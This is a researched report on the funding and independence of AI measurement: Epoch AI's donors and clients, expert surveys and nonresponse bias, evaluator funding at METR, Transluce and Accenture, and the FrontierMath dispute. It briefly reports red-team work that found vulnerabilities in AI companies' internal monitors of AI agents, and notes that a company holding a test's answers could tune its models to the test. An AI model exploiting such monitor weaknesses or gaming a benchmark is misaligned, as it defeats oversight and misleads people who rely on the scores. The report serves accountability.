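These percentages are shares of itemised donations, not total income. The list leaves out smaller gifts and gives no amounts for a Schmidt Sciences grant or for paid work. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's grants came to $8.57 million, about 83% of the $10.3 million Epoch AI raised that year from "donors and collaborators", assuming that both figures follow the same accounting. Epoch spent $5 million in 2025, 70% more than the year before, and had 21 full-time staff.

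### Paid work and shares

Four of the companies whose models Epoch tracks have also been its customers. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, and in 2026 it paid for an audit of the benchmark's data and for software to verify solutions to open problems. Google DeepMind has paid for model evaluations, a joint report and a test of its "AI co-mathematician". xAI commissioned an evaluation of Grok 4's mathematics, and Anthropic paid for a small pilot in 2024. Other clients include the UK government, the hedge fund Bridgewater and METR, which paid for a software engineering benchmark. Epoch may leave engagements under $30,000 off its list of paid work.

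Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), by its director Jaime Sevilla, explains that Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising its clients. Profits pay for public research. Sevilla had disclosed OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark only to contributors who asked, and he also promised to name the funder of every new benchmark.

Epoch's funding page lists questions Epoch asks before accepting a partner, including whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. Sevilla's otherwise similar list from June 2025 does not include that question. The test is sensible, but asking about independence is weaker than requiring it, and outsiders cannot check how Epoch answered the question for any particular client without seeing the contracts. The question also covers only publishable work, and Epoch delivers some private reports.

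Epoch also holds semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio. It expects them to rise when AI is booming, which is when it thinks its work matters most. The funding page does not give the size of the holding or name the companies. Epoch publishes estimates of chip sales and demand, so it has some financial interest in the industry it measures, as do some of its donors. The holding is more likely to make Epoch slightly favor high estimates, which already involve guesswork, than to lead it to influence Nvidia's share price, since it is probably too small to do that.

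The AI news outlet Transformer has a stricter rule. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars staff from owning AI-related funds or individual shares in companies they cover, but allows broad index funds. Epoch would lose little by adopting the same policy for its reserves. It would give up some of its hedge, but the hedge has a weakness anyway, because if AI shares crashed, Epoch's savings would shrink just as its commercial clients were cutting their budgets.

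### Concentration and capture

Donor concentration means that most of an organisation's money comes from one source, which anyone can check from a list of grants. Capture means that the donor's wishes change what the organisation publishes. Concentration makes capture easier because the organisation has more to lose by annoying its donor, but receiving 96% of its money from one donor is not evidence that capture has happened.

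The terms of the grants are somewhat reassuring. Only $3.41 million of Coefficient Giving's money, about 7%, was for a specific purpose, so Epoch mostly decides for itself what to study. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, told Epoch AI that its reports were a frequent source of numbers for an analysis of AI timelines that informs Coefficient Giving's grants. This gives Coefficient Giving a good reason to want the data to be right, though it may check numbers less carefully when they fit what it already believes.

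Epoch's staff have different views of AI. Co-founder Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Another co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which aims to automate work. Not all of Epoch's findings are alarming. In October 2026, Epoch's *Data Insights* reported no detectable rise in the share of US adults affected by cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5.

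The board's membership is less reassuring. In January 2026 its four members were Sevilla, Maria de la Lama, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson both used to work at Open Philanthropy. People who have worked together tend to agree on which questions are interesting, so some data could go uncollected even if no one changed an estimate. When Epoch appealed for money that month, it said larger donations would let it extend its satellite tracking to China and test leading open models more consistently. If a donor turns down a project like that, readers see a gap in the data and have no way of knowing why.

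### If the main grant ended

The existing data would remain available, because Epoch lets anyone download and reuse it, but it would soon be out of date. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a list frozen for twelve months could miss runs five times larger than anything on it. The method based on test scores would also become less accurate, because newer models reach the same scores with less compute.

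If Epoch lost its main donor, its other donors could not fill the gap at their current level of giving. Those with listed amounts gave $1.385 million in 2025, enough for about 14 weeks of that year's spending. Epoch would have to cut back or sell more work, and AI companies and investors are among its most likely customers. They would probably pay for model tests and private advice before they paid for a free public spreadsheet. Epoch would therefore depend more on money from the companies it measures, which its main donor's funding lets it avoid for now. The October 2026 grant would cover four and a half years at the 2025 rate of spending, but less than three if spending has risen by another 70%.

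Cost would not stop a rival. Epoch's entire 2025 budget, which also paid for benchmarks and podcasts, would have covered about 70 minutes of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, as estimated by Epoch. Still, Sevilla wrote in 2025 that he knew of no other organisation in the same niche. The closest he named were Our World in Data, the AI Index and Artificial Analysis. The AI Index takes its compute data from Epoch, and Artificial Analysis mainly tests models.

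Other researchers can produce parts of the data. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* used bottlenecks in the chip supply chain to project that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents, which implies a starting point of 10 million. Epoch later estimated 9.6 million for the first quarter of 2025, a figure Stanford HAI reproduces. The agreement is encouraging, though both groups may have relied on the same analysts and company accounts. A forecast is also a one-off project that nobody has to update every quarter.

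Commercial firms already collect some of the data, and Epoch uses third-party analysts' estimates in its own models. But firms that sell data have little reason to give it away or explain exactly how they produced it. Their figures may also measure something other than computing power. Stanford HAI uses data from one such firm, Cloudscene, to count 5,427 data centres in the United States, but warns that the count doesn't reflect their size or computing capacity.

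Governments could get much better figures by requiring developers to report them. The United States did so briefly under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the EU, Article 52 of the AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model meets the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. Developers must also document their training compute and give the figure to the AI Office on request. The Act treats that documentation as confidential, so the public would learn the models' names but would still need someone like Epoch to estimate their training compute.

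## Expert surveys: who is asked, who answers and who pays

Researchers ask experts when AI will outperform human workers and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, because they have nothing like the satellite images and company accounts that outsiders can use to check estimates of computing power. Two projects run such surveys repeatedly. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in summer 2025 and sends its panel new questions about once a month.

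### Who gets an invitation

AI Impacts builds its sampling frame, the list of people it could invite to a survey, from researchers with recent papers. For the 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from five leading conferences and a journal. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people answered. The survey took about 16 minutes and paid $50 or the equivalent.

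If everyone had claimed the money, payments would have totaled $138,900. Grace gives a rough figure of $100,000 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey. Neither figure includes staff time.

| AI Impacts wave | Whom it invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors from two conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors from the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
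| 2023 | Every author it could reach from six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | Authors from top AI venues | 1,580 | Probably below 8% |

The last response rate is an inference. The number of respondents comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Grace mentions in passing that "tens of thousands" of people did not respond that year. Even 20,000 non-respondents would put the rate below 8%.

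LEAP selects people by field instead. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered: 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. So did 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The "expert" median depends partly on the mix of experts the organisers choose. If they replaced half the think-tank researchers with economists, the median could move even if no one changed their mind.

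A panel also loses people at two stages, first when they decline to join and then when they skip a wave. If 30% of those invited join and 80% of members answer a given wave, the answers come from 24% of those invited.

Survey results can depend heavily on who counts as an expert. In an earlier FRI study that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. Neither group has a record of predicting extinctions, so it is hard to say whose estimate deserves more weight.

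### What reports quote, and how wording changes it

The best-known result from 2023 is a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. Grace and colleagues defined this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three estimates, each pairing a year with a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%.

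*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the 2047 date. It also reports that LEAP's median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. However, its discussion of wording effects misstates the AI Impacts question as asking about a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. That is a much easier milestone than the survey's actual one, beating humans at everything.

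The 2023 respondents were very sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The questions also differed in other ways. Only in the task question were people told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation question came after questions on particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

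The question format affected the answers even when the event was identical. Half the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of the event, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 34 years. The published date of 2047 blends the two, so it depends partly on the organisers' decision to split the sample evenly.

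The median estimate was 5% among respondents asked about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 10% among those asked about this happening because humans could not control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that a vivid cause raises the estimate.

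The problem with LEAP was different: how FRI reported one answer. Its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey question was what share of LEAP's panellists would later say that the rapid scenario best matched reality. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. After readers objected, FRI changed its report to match the question.

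*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also objects that even the slow scenario assumed progress that was in doubt. The scenario included household robots, which forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect until mid-2032, although the Metaculus question had more detailed conditions. A panellist who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no scenario to choose.

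### Nonresponse bias

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those who answer a survey differ from those who do not. For an average,

bias = (1 − response rate) × (mean of respondents − mean of nonrespondents)

In the 2023 survey, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 9%. Suppose the people who ignored the invitation would have said 5% on average. At a 15% response rate,

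bias = 0.85 × (9 − 5) = 3.4 percentage points

and the true mean for everyone invited would be 5.6%. With a 60% response rate, the same difference of opinion would cause an error of only 1.6 points. If the two groups agreed, there would be no bias at any response rate.

The formula can also test the claim that most AI researchers see a serious risk. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Respondents made up 15% of those invited, so the respondents who held this view were 8.7% of everyone invited. For a majority of everyone invited to hold it, at least 48.6% of nonrespondents would have to share it. The claim therefore fails if the share among nonrespondents is more than about nine points lower than among respondents. Only a much larger gap would overturn the weaker claim that many AI researchers are worried.

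Self-selection can produce bigger gaps than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the extinction question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts survey. The audience had chosen to attend, most of them presumably weren't AI researchers, and they answered more than two years after the AI Impacts respondents, so the comparison shows only how much the choice of respondents can matter.

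### What the organisers checked

AI Impacts took more care over this than most. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The organisers first tested the survey on two small groups, paying only one, and then paid everyone because the paid group responded substantially more often. In 2022 they had varied the logos on the invitation, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Before reminders, 8% to 9% of people responded, whichever logos they saw.

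They also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar skew in an independent 2019 survey, whose respondents were less cited than nonrespondents and more likely to be academics.

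These comparisons can rule out a large bias only if it is related to something the researchers measured. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first wave, says so. For example, two professors of the same age, sex and citation count can disagree completely about the risk of extinction, and one of them may be more inclined to answer the survey.

Grace's best reply concerns people with little interest in the subject. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or something similar. Worried enthusiasts therefore can't be the whole explanation for the headline figure. (The paper's appendix is less clear about people who had thought about it a lot. In one table, 71% of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. In another their median is 5%, and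 both figures cannot be true of the same people.)

This reply does not address the opposite kind of selection, in which researchers decline to take part because they disapprove of such surveys. In 2024 AI Impacts invited nonrespondents to explain why they had not responded. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One objected that long-term risks would get attention at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve volunteers are far too few to estimate how common such objections are.

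Grace also argues that 15% is a respectable response rate, since another recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. In the online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter thought the rate did not seriously undermine the conclusions. But a survey with a typical response rate can still be biased, and government statisticians worry even when rates are much higher than this.

### The price of a follow-up

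The direct remedy for nonresponse bias is to choose some nonrespondents at random and try much harder to get their answers. Grace herself suggests estimating the bias by paying some people far more than $50 to respond.

Suppose AI Impacts picked 400 nonrespondents and offered them $250 each, and half accepted. It would spend $50,000 on payments, plus staff time to chase people. With 200 answers, the margin of error on a percentage near 50% is about seven points either way, just small enough to detect the nine-point gap that would overturn the majority claim. The 200 who still refused would remain a problem, but they would represent 42.5% of everyone originally invited, compared with the 85% whose opinions are missing now.

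That is a modest sum beside the payments for the main survey, and inviting fewer people to a future wave could cover it. A thousand answers from a well-chosen sample with a good follow-up would be better evidence of AI researchers' views than 2,778 answers without one, because extra respondents reduce random error but not nonresponse bias.

### Long gaps and changing samples

AI Impacts ran its first two survey waves six years apart and the next two at intervals of about a year. The expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then by 13 years in about 14 months. Nobody can tell from the series whether opinion was steady for the first six years or moved and then returned.

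The sample also changed, from two venues to six. The average can change because people change their minds or because different people answer. In 2023, respondents who earned their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. If their share rose from 20% to 50%, the average date would move about three years earlier even if nobody changed their mind.

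Grace and colleagues checked whether the new venues explained the shift. Authors from the original two conferences gave a date for high-level machine intelligence within about three months of the date the others gave, so the new venues can't explain the 13-year shift in that forecast. For the automation of all occupations, the two groups differed by about six years. That is small beside the 48-year shift in that forecast, but it would matter in a year when the forecast moved less.

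Asking the same people again is the surest way to isolate a change of opinion. The 2019 survey, which *Forecasting AI Progress* and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) both report, did this with some participants from 2016. LEAP was designed to do this, but Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows that LEAP did not update an earlier question until its eighth wave. Because some members drop out, researchers still have to compare only the answers of people who took part both times.

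A panel is useful only if someone keeps paying for it. Grace writes that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so a shortage probably doesn't explain the six-year gap. But a grant for one large survey doesn't commit anyone to funding the next. At $50 each, paying 500 previous respondents to answer its main questions would cost AI Impacts $25,000 a year. Keeping staff to run the survey on schedule is harder. The 2024 results were still unpublished in October 2025, by which time AI had changed a good deal.

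### Employers and sponsors

Some respondents to these surveys have a financial interest in AI. Industry professionals made up 21% of LEAP's experts in wave 2. The share depends on the group a survey samples from. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk, and of those who gave an employer, 4% worked at a frontier AI company and another 13% at other companies.

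An AI company employee with shares might, even sincerely, exaggerate how fast the technology is improving or play down its dangers. The available comparisons show little sign of this. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* treats AI company employees as a separate group, alongside economists, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median member of every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. But sorting people by employer hides some financial dependence on companies, since a professor whose laboratory is funded by a company's grant counts as an academic.

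Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys. Coefficient Giving also recommended $6,305,675 over three years for FRI, according to the grant text copied in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*. The stated aims were to improve public policy and "reduce existential risk". The grant predates LEAP and covers other work, so it doesn't show what the panel costs. Coefficient Giving has also funded Epoch AI and the AI Incident Database.

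Grace finds it unlikely that the survey is biased to please funders, because much of the money goes to respondents and it would be strange to spend $100,000 reducing bias only to reintroduce it for the donor. This is a good answer to the charge of deliberate distortion. FRI's record also counts against the charge, since the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is unlikely to have pleased a donor worried about extinction.

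Sponsors can still influence which questions get asked. The 2023 survey covered everyday harms, and 86% of those asked thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. But respondents could only rate those harms on a four-step scale from "no concern" to "extreme concern", while they gave numerical probabilities for extinction in response to several differently worded questions. Someone summarizing the survey can therefore quote a percentage chance of human extinction but not of harm from deepfakes.

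## Model tests: who pays the evaluators

Donors who fund an expert survey have no AI model to sell, but the company that built a model often has the most money to pay for testing it and the most to lose from a bad result. Some evaluators refuse that company's money, some accept it, and others rely on taxes, investors or customers.

### Where the money comes from

The two best-known government testers are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2023, the UK government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the British institute. Congress allowed the American centre's forerunner up to $10 million in the 2024 budget. Both sums date from the testers' early days and are a poor guide to their current spending.

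Commercial firms sell results or services. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and private benchmarking. LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, raised $100 million from investors in May 2025. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients (Curi, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026). A client choosing an AI system has good reason to want to know about its flaws, but it pays for answers about its own use of the system and doesn't have to share them.

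Donations support METR and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for inspecting AI systems. The table's sums for METR come from METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) and *Updates*. Those for Transluce come from its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, and those for Accenture, a consulting firm, come from Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

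| Evaluator | Who pays | Published sums |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors; a small contract with the European AI Office | About $17 million in October 2024; commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 |
| Transluce | Donors, including staff of AI companies | 38% of 2025 revenue came from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Epoch AI | Donors; clients, including companies whose models it tests | Latest large grant: $22.7 million in October 2026 |
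| UK AI Security Institute | UK taxpayers | £100 million for its forerunner, 2023 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US taxpayers | Up to $10 million for its forerunner, 2024 |
| Accenture | Anthropic, for its evaluation of Anthropic | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years from September 2026 |
| LMArena | Investors and customers | $100 million from investors, May 2025 |

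These sums are not directly comparable, since some are grants, some promises and some expectations, but they differ greatly in scale. If METR spread its $71 million over three years, it would have about $24 million a year. Anthropic's side of the Accenture plan alone comes to at least $200 million a year, about eight times as much.

### METR's donors and its rules

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. The project raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with METR and the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million. METR's current list of donors includes individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy. The list, which is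 incomplete, does not include Coefficient Giving, which supplies most of Epoch AI's donations.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models itself, is also a donor to METR. METR's only other public funding is a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, which it advises on how to assess the risk that developers lose control of their systems. METR describes the contract as a small part of its income but doesn't give the amount.

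METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also bans gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, including gifts made through intermediaries at an employee's direction. For example, a donor-advised fund legally owns the money an employee puts into it but usually follows the employee's recommendations, so the ban covers a gift the employee directs through the fund, even though the transfer is in the fund's name.

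Under an earlier, looser rule, METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, provided they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Tightening the rule probably lost METR a good deal in donations, because people who work at AI companies are unusually likely both to care about AI risk and to have money to give.

Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, though its policy allows them. It relies on disclosure, publishing these percentages every year and stating, when it reports on a company's model, whether that company, its immediate competitors or their employees have given it money.

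Including competitors is sensible, since a donor with Anthropic shares could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. But the definition of "developer employee" has a gap, because it covers only people who worked for a developer when they donated. An engineer who resigns in March and donates in April counts as an ordinary donor, even if most of their wealth is still in the company's shares.

Neither approach can remove personal ties. Curi reported criticism of METR for its links to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. Such ties are common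 because the field is small. Ajeya Cotra, for example, was on Epoch AI's board in January 2026 and is on METR's technical staff. METR's conflict of interest policy requires its reports to disclose any conflict it cannot mitigate. A specialist evaluator probably can't offer more than that unless it hires only people who have never worked at or with a leading AI company.

### Do free tokens count as funding?

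METR refuses company money but says it uses "significant free tokens". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which METR uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

The case for ignoring the free tokens is strongest when METR uses them for evaluations. A carmaker that lends a car for a crash test has not paid the tester, who ends up no richer. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and for engineering, which is now largely done by having AI write and run code. Without them, METR would have to pay for that work, as any organisation would, so the tokens replace cash.

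Transluce defines funding as monetary donations or revenue, which leaves out compute credits. It treats them as "non-monetary resources" and discloses them in the research that used them. This is a reasonable compromise, but it does not tell readers how much the help is worth. A more useful figure would be

in-kind share = value of free tokens / (cash income + value of free tokens)

An evaluator that received $10 million in cash and $2 million of free tokens, valued at list prices, would have an in-kind share of 17%. METR does not publish a value for its tokens, so outsiders cannot calculate its share. List prices would also overstate the company's cost of providing the tokens, because it pays only for the computing.

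If the companies stopped giving METR free tokens, it could probably keep testing models that anyone can buy. As a very rough guide to the cost, Coefficient Giving granted Epoch AI $600,000 for a "compute budget" in July 2026, less than 1% of what METR raised around the same time. METR's tests involve long tasks that use many tokens, so it could easily need ten times as much, but it could afford even $6 million. It would still need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

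METR's claim that it takes no company funding is therefore accurate only if "funding" means money. METR could settle most of the argument by publishing every year the list value of the tokens it receives from each company, as Transluce does with donations.

### FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over a company paying for its own test concerns FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI. Epoch approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, according to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot. OpenAI ordered and owned 300 problems. It would also see the solutions, except those to a planned "holdout" set of 50, which Epoch would withhold to check for cheating. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results,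 but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for the benchmark. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them to avoid email and shared online editors to prevent leaks. Most of them apparently did not know that an AI company would receive the answers. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, it had asked OpenAI for permission to name the company, but OpenAI had not yet given it. The first four versions of the paper did not mention OpenAI.

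On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of 25.2%. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. The same day, a fifth version of the paper thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch had received permission to disclose that support just before the announcement, but did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

A contractor who had worked on the benchmark objected in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch to keep the funding secret until the day OpenAI unveiled o3.

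The complaint was partly about consent, because some mathematicians might have refused to help build a test for OpenAI's use and nobody gave them the choice. It was also about whether the score meant anything. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Several commenters wanted that in writing. One of the mathematicians doubted that even a written promise would help, since nobody outside could check it.

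Commenters also pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. If it holds the questions and answers, it can score dozens of experimental models and keep only the design changes that raise the score, which fits its research to the test. A rival that can only ask Epoch for an occasional score cannot do this. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so with o3. One commenter who took this concern seriously still thought the benchmark did more good than harm because it informed the public about AI progress.

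Besiroglu apologised and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with contributors. He wrote that the contract prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money, but Epoch later stated that it had been free to tell contributors an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts can be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name it. In that case, Epoch could have told every mathematician about the sponsorship from the start, and it admits it told only some of them.

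Besiroglu implied in his reply that the holdout set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the team was still developing it and would use it to test OpenAI's model on problems the company had never seen. Epoch then disclosed in a statement that OpenAI would receive the holdout questions, though not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that Epoch could no longer run the test Glazer had promised.

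Withholding the solutions still prevents the simplest kind of cheating, but 50 problems make a blunt instrument. For a model that scores 25% on them, the standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) = 0.061

so the 95% margin is about 12 percentage points either way. The set could expose a company that had inflated its score from 5% to 25%, but probably not one that had inflated it from 20%.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. The gap between this result and OpenAI's December score shows why a company's score on a test it owns needs checking. It does not prove that the original score was false, because Epoch used a newer set of problems and the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested.

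Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part. Its benchmark page now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access to a subset of the problems, so that access outlasted the scandal. The benchmark also had a more basic flaw. According to the same page, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, leaving a set of 338. Some of those errors may not have changed any scores, but forecasters and journalists had spent a year and a half quoting results from a test with mistakes in a large part of it. OpenAI funded the 2026 audit of the benchmark's data, so the company with the greatest interest in the scores helped pay for checking the questions, perhaps because no one else had offered to.

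### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would embed evaluators at Anthropic. They would have access comparable to an employee's. They would attack models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended, and test safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work.

The $2 billion in the headline of Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) is the total both companies expect to spend on building capacity over five years, not the price of the evaluation. It does not show how much of Anthropic's money will go to Accenture. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but said that neither exists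 yet.

Accenture's business with Anthropic may be a larger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group with about 30,000 Accenture staff trained on Claude, according to Anthropic. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in its largest deployment to date. The companies also planned to sell a joint product and develop others for banks, hospitals and governments. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore reduce Accenture's sales, even if a pooled fund paid for the evaluation.

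Accenture has some reasons to be candid. It is too large for its survival to depend on one evaluation contract, and a cover-up would damage its reputation with every other client. It also has a similar partnership with OpenAI, announced days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). If customers left Claude for a competitor, Accenture could help them move. Faculty also brings relevant experience. When Accenture announced in January 2026 that it would buy the firm, Faculty had more than 400 AI specialists and was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety, as eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026) reported. But the Faculty team may have different incentives from its parent company, because a team that exists largely to evaluate AI developers has more to lose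 from offending one.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what the company wants from evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The update also announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

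METR and Accenture now do similar work inside Anthropic, but donors fund METR's work and Anthropic pays for Accenture's. If both publish findings on the same model, comparing them would give readers better evidence about the effect of payment than any policy document. The comparison would need care, because refusing money does not give an evaluator control over publication. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

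### Too few people and harder tests

METR has told donors that hiring is the main limit on its research and that fundraising limits its hiring, because it competes with AI companies for the same people. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs. But as a nonprofit, METR cannot offer shares, which can be worth more to an AI researcher than the salary. METR lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership.

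The $71 million should make salaries less of a problem, but demand for evaluators is also growing. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, and Accenture will now be recruiting from the same small pool of people. The shortage favours evaluators that charge the companies they test, because they can raise their fees to pay for staff, while those that rely on donations have to persuade somebody to give more.

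A few more testers could make a real difference. In March 2026 METR reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and found new weaknesses there. If one or two people can find flaws in three weeks that the developer missed, testers are unlikely to have found most of the flaws.

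Tests also become more expensive as models improve. To measure a time horizon, METR has to find out how long human professionals take to complete each task. Suppose it pays three people $100 an hour each to attempt a task. A task of two and a half hours costs $750. If the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, after 21 months METR needs 20-hour tasks, which cost $6,000 each. It can use fewer tasks or fewer people, but the results become less certain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

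Written questions can also be expensive. In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a commenter used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems. For the 300 problems OpenAI ordered, the same method gives roughly $190,000 to $1.1 million, or $630 to $3,800 per problem, before the cost of correcting errors. Foundations could afford that, but OpenAI was willing to pay when Epoch was looking for money.

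The shortage also affects which companies get close attention. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, METR's list of updates included seven reviews or tests devoted to Anthropic, three to OpenAI and none to Google, Meta or xAI. The list does not cover all of METR's work, and Google and Meta took part in its Frontier Risk Report. The imbalance probably reflects which companies invite METR in more than where METR sees the greatest danger. But METR has 25 technical staff, so each extra review of a cooperative company takes time it could have spent testing another company's public models.

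Some questions go unanswered even for well-tested models. Curi noted that parts of the evaluation system grew out of companies' efforts to market new models, for example with coding and mathematics scores. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, complained that many evaluations do not measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary. A developer gains little from advertising either measurement, and a customer who pays for them may keep the results private.

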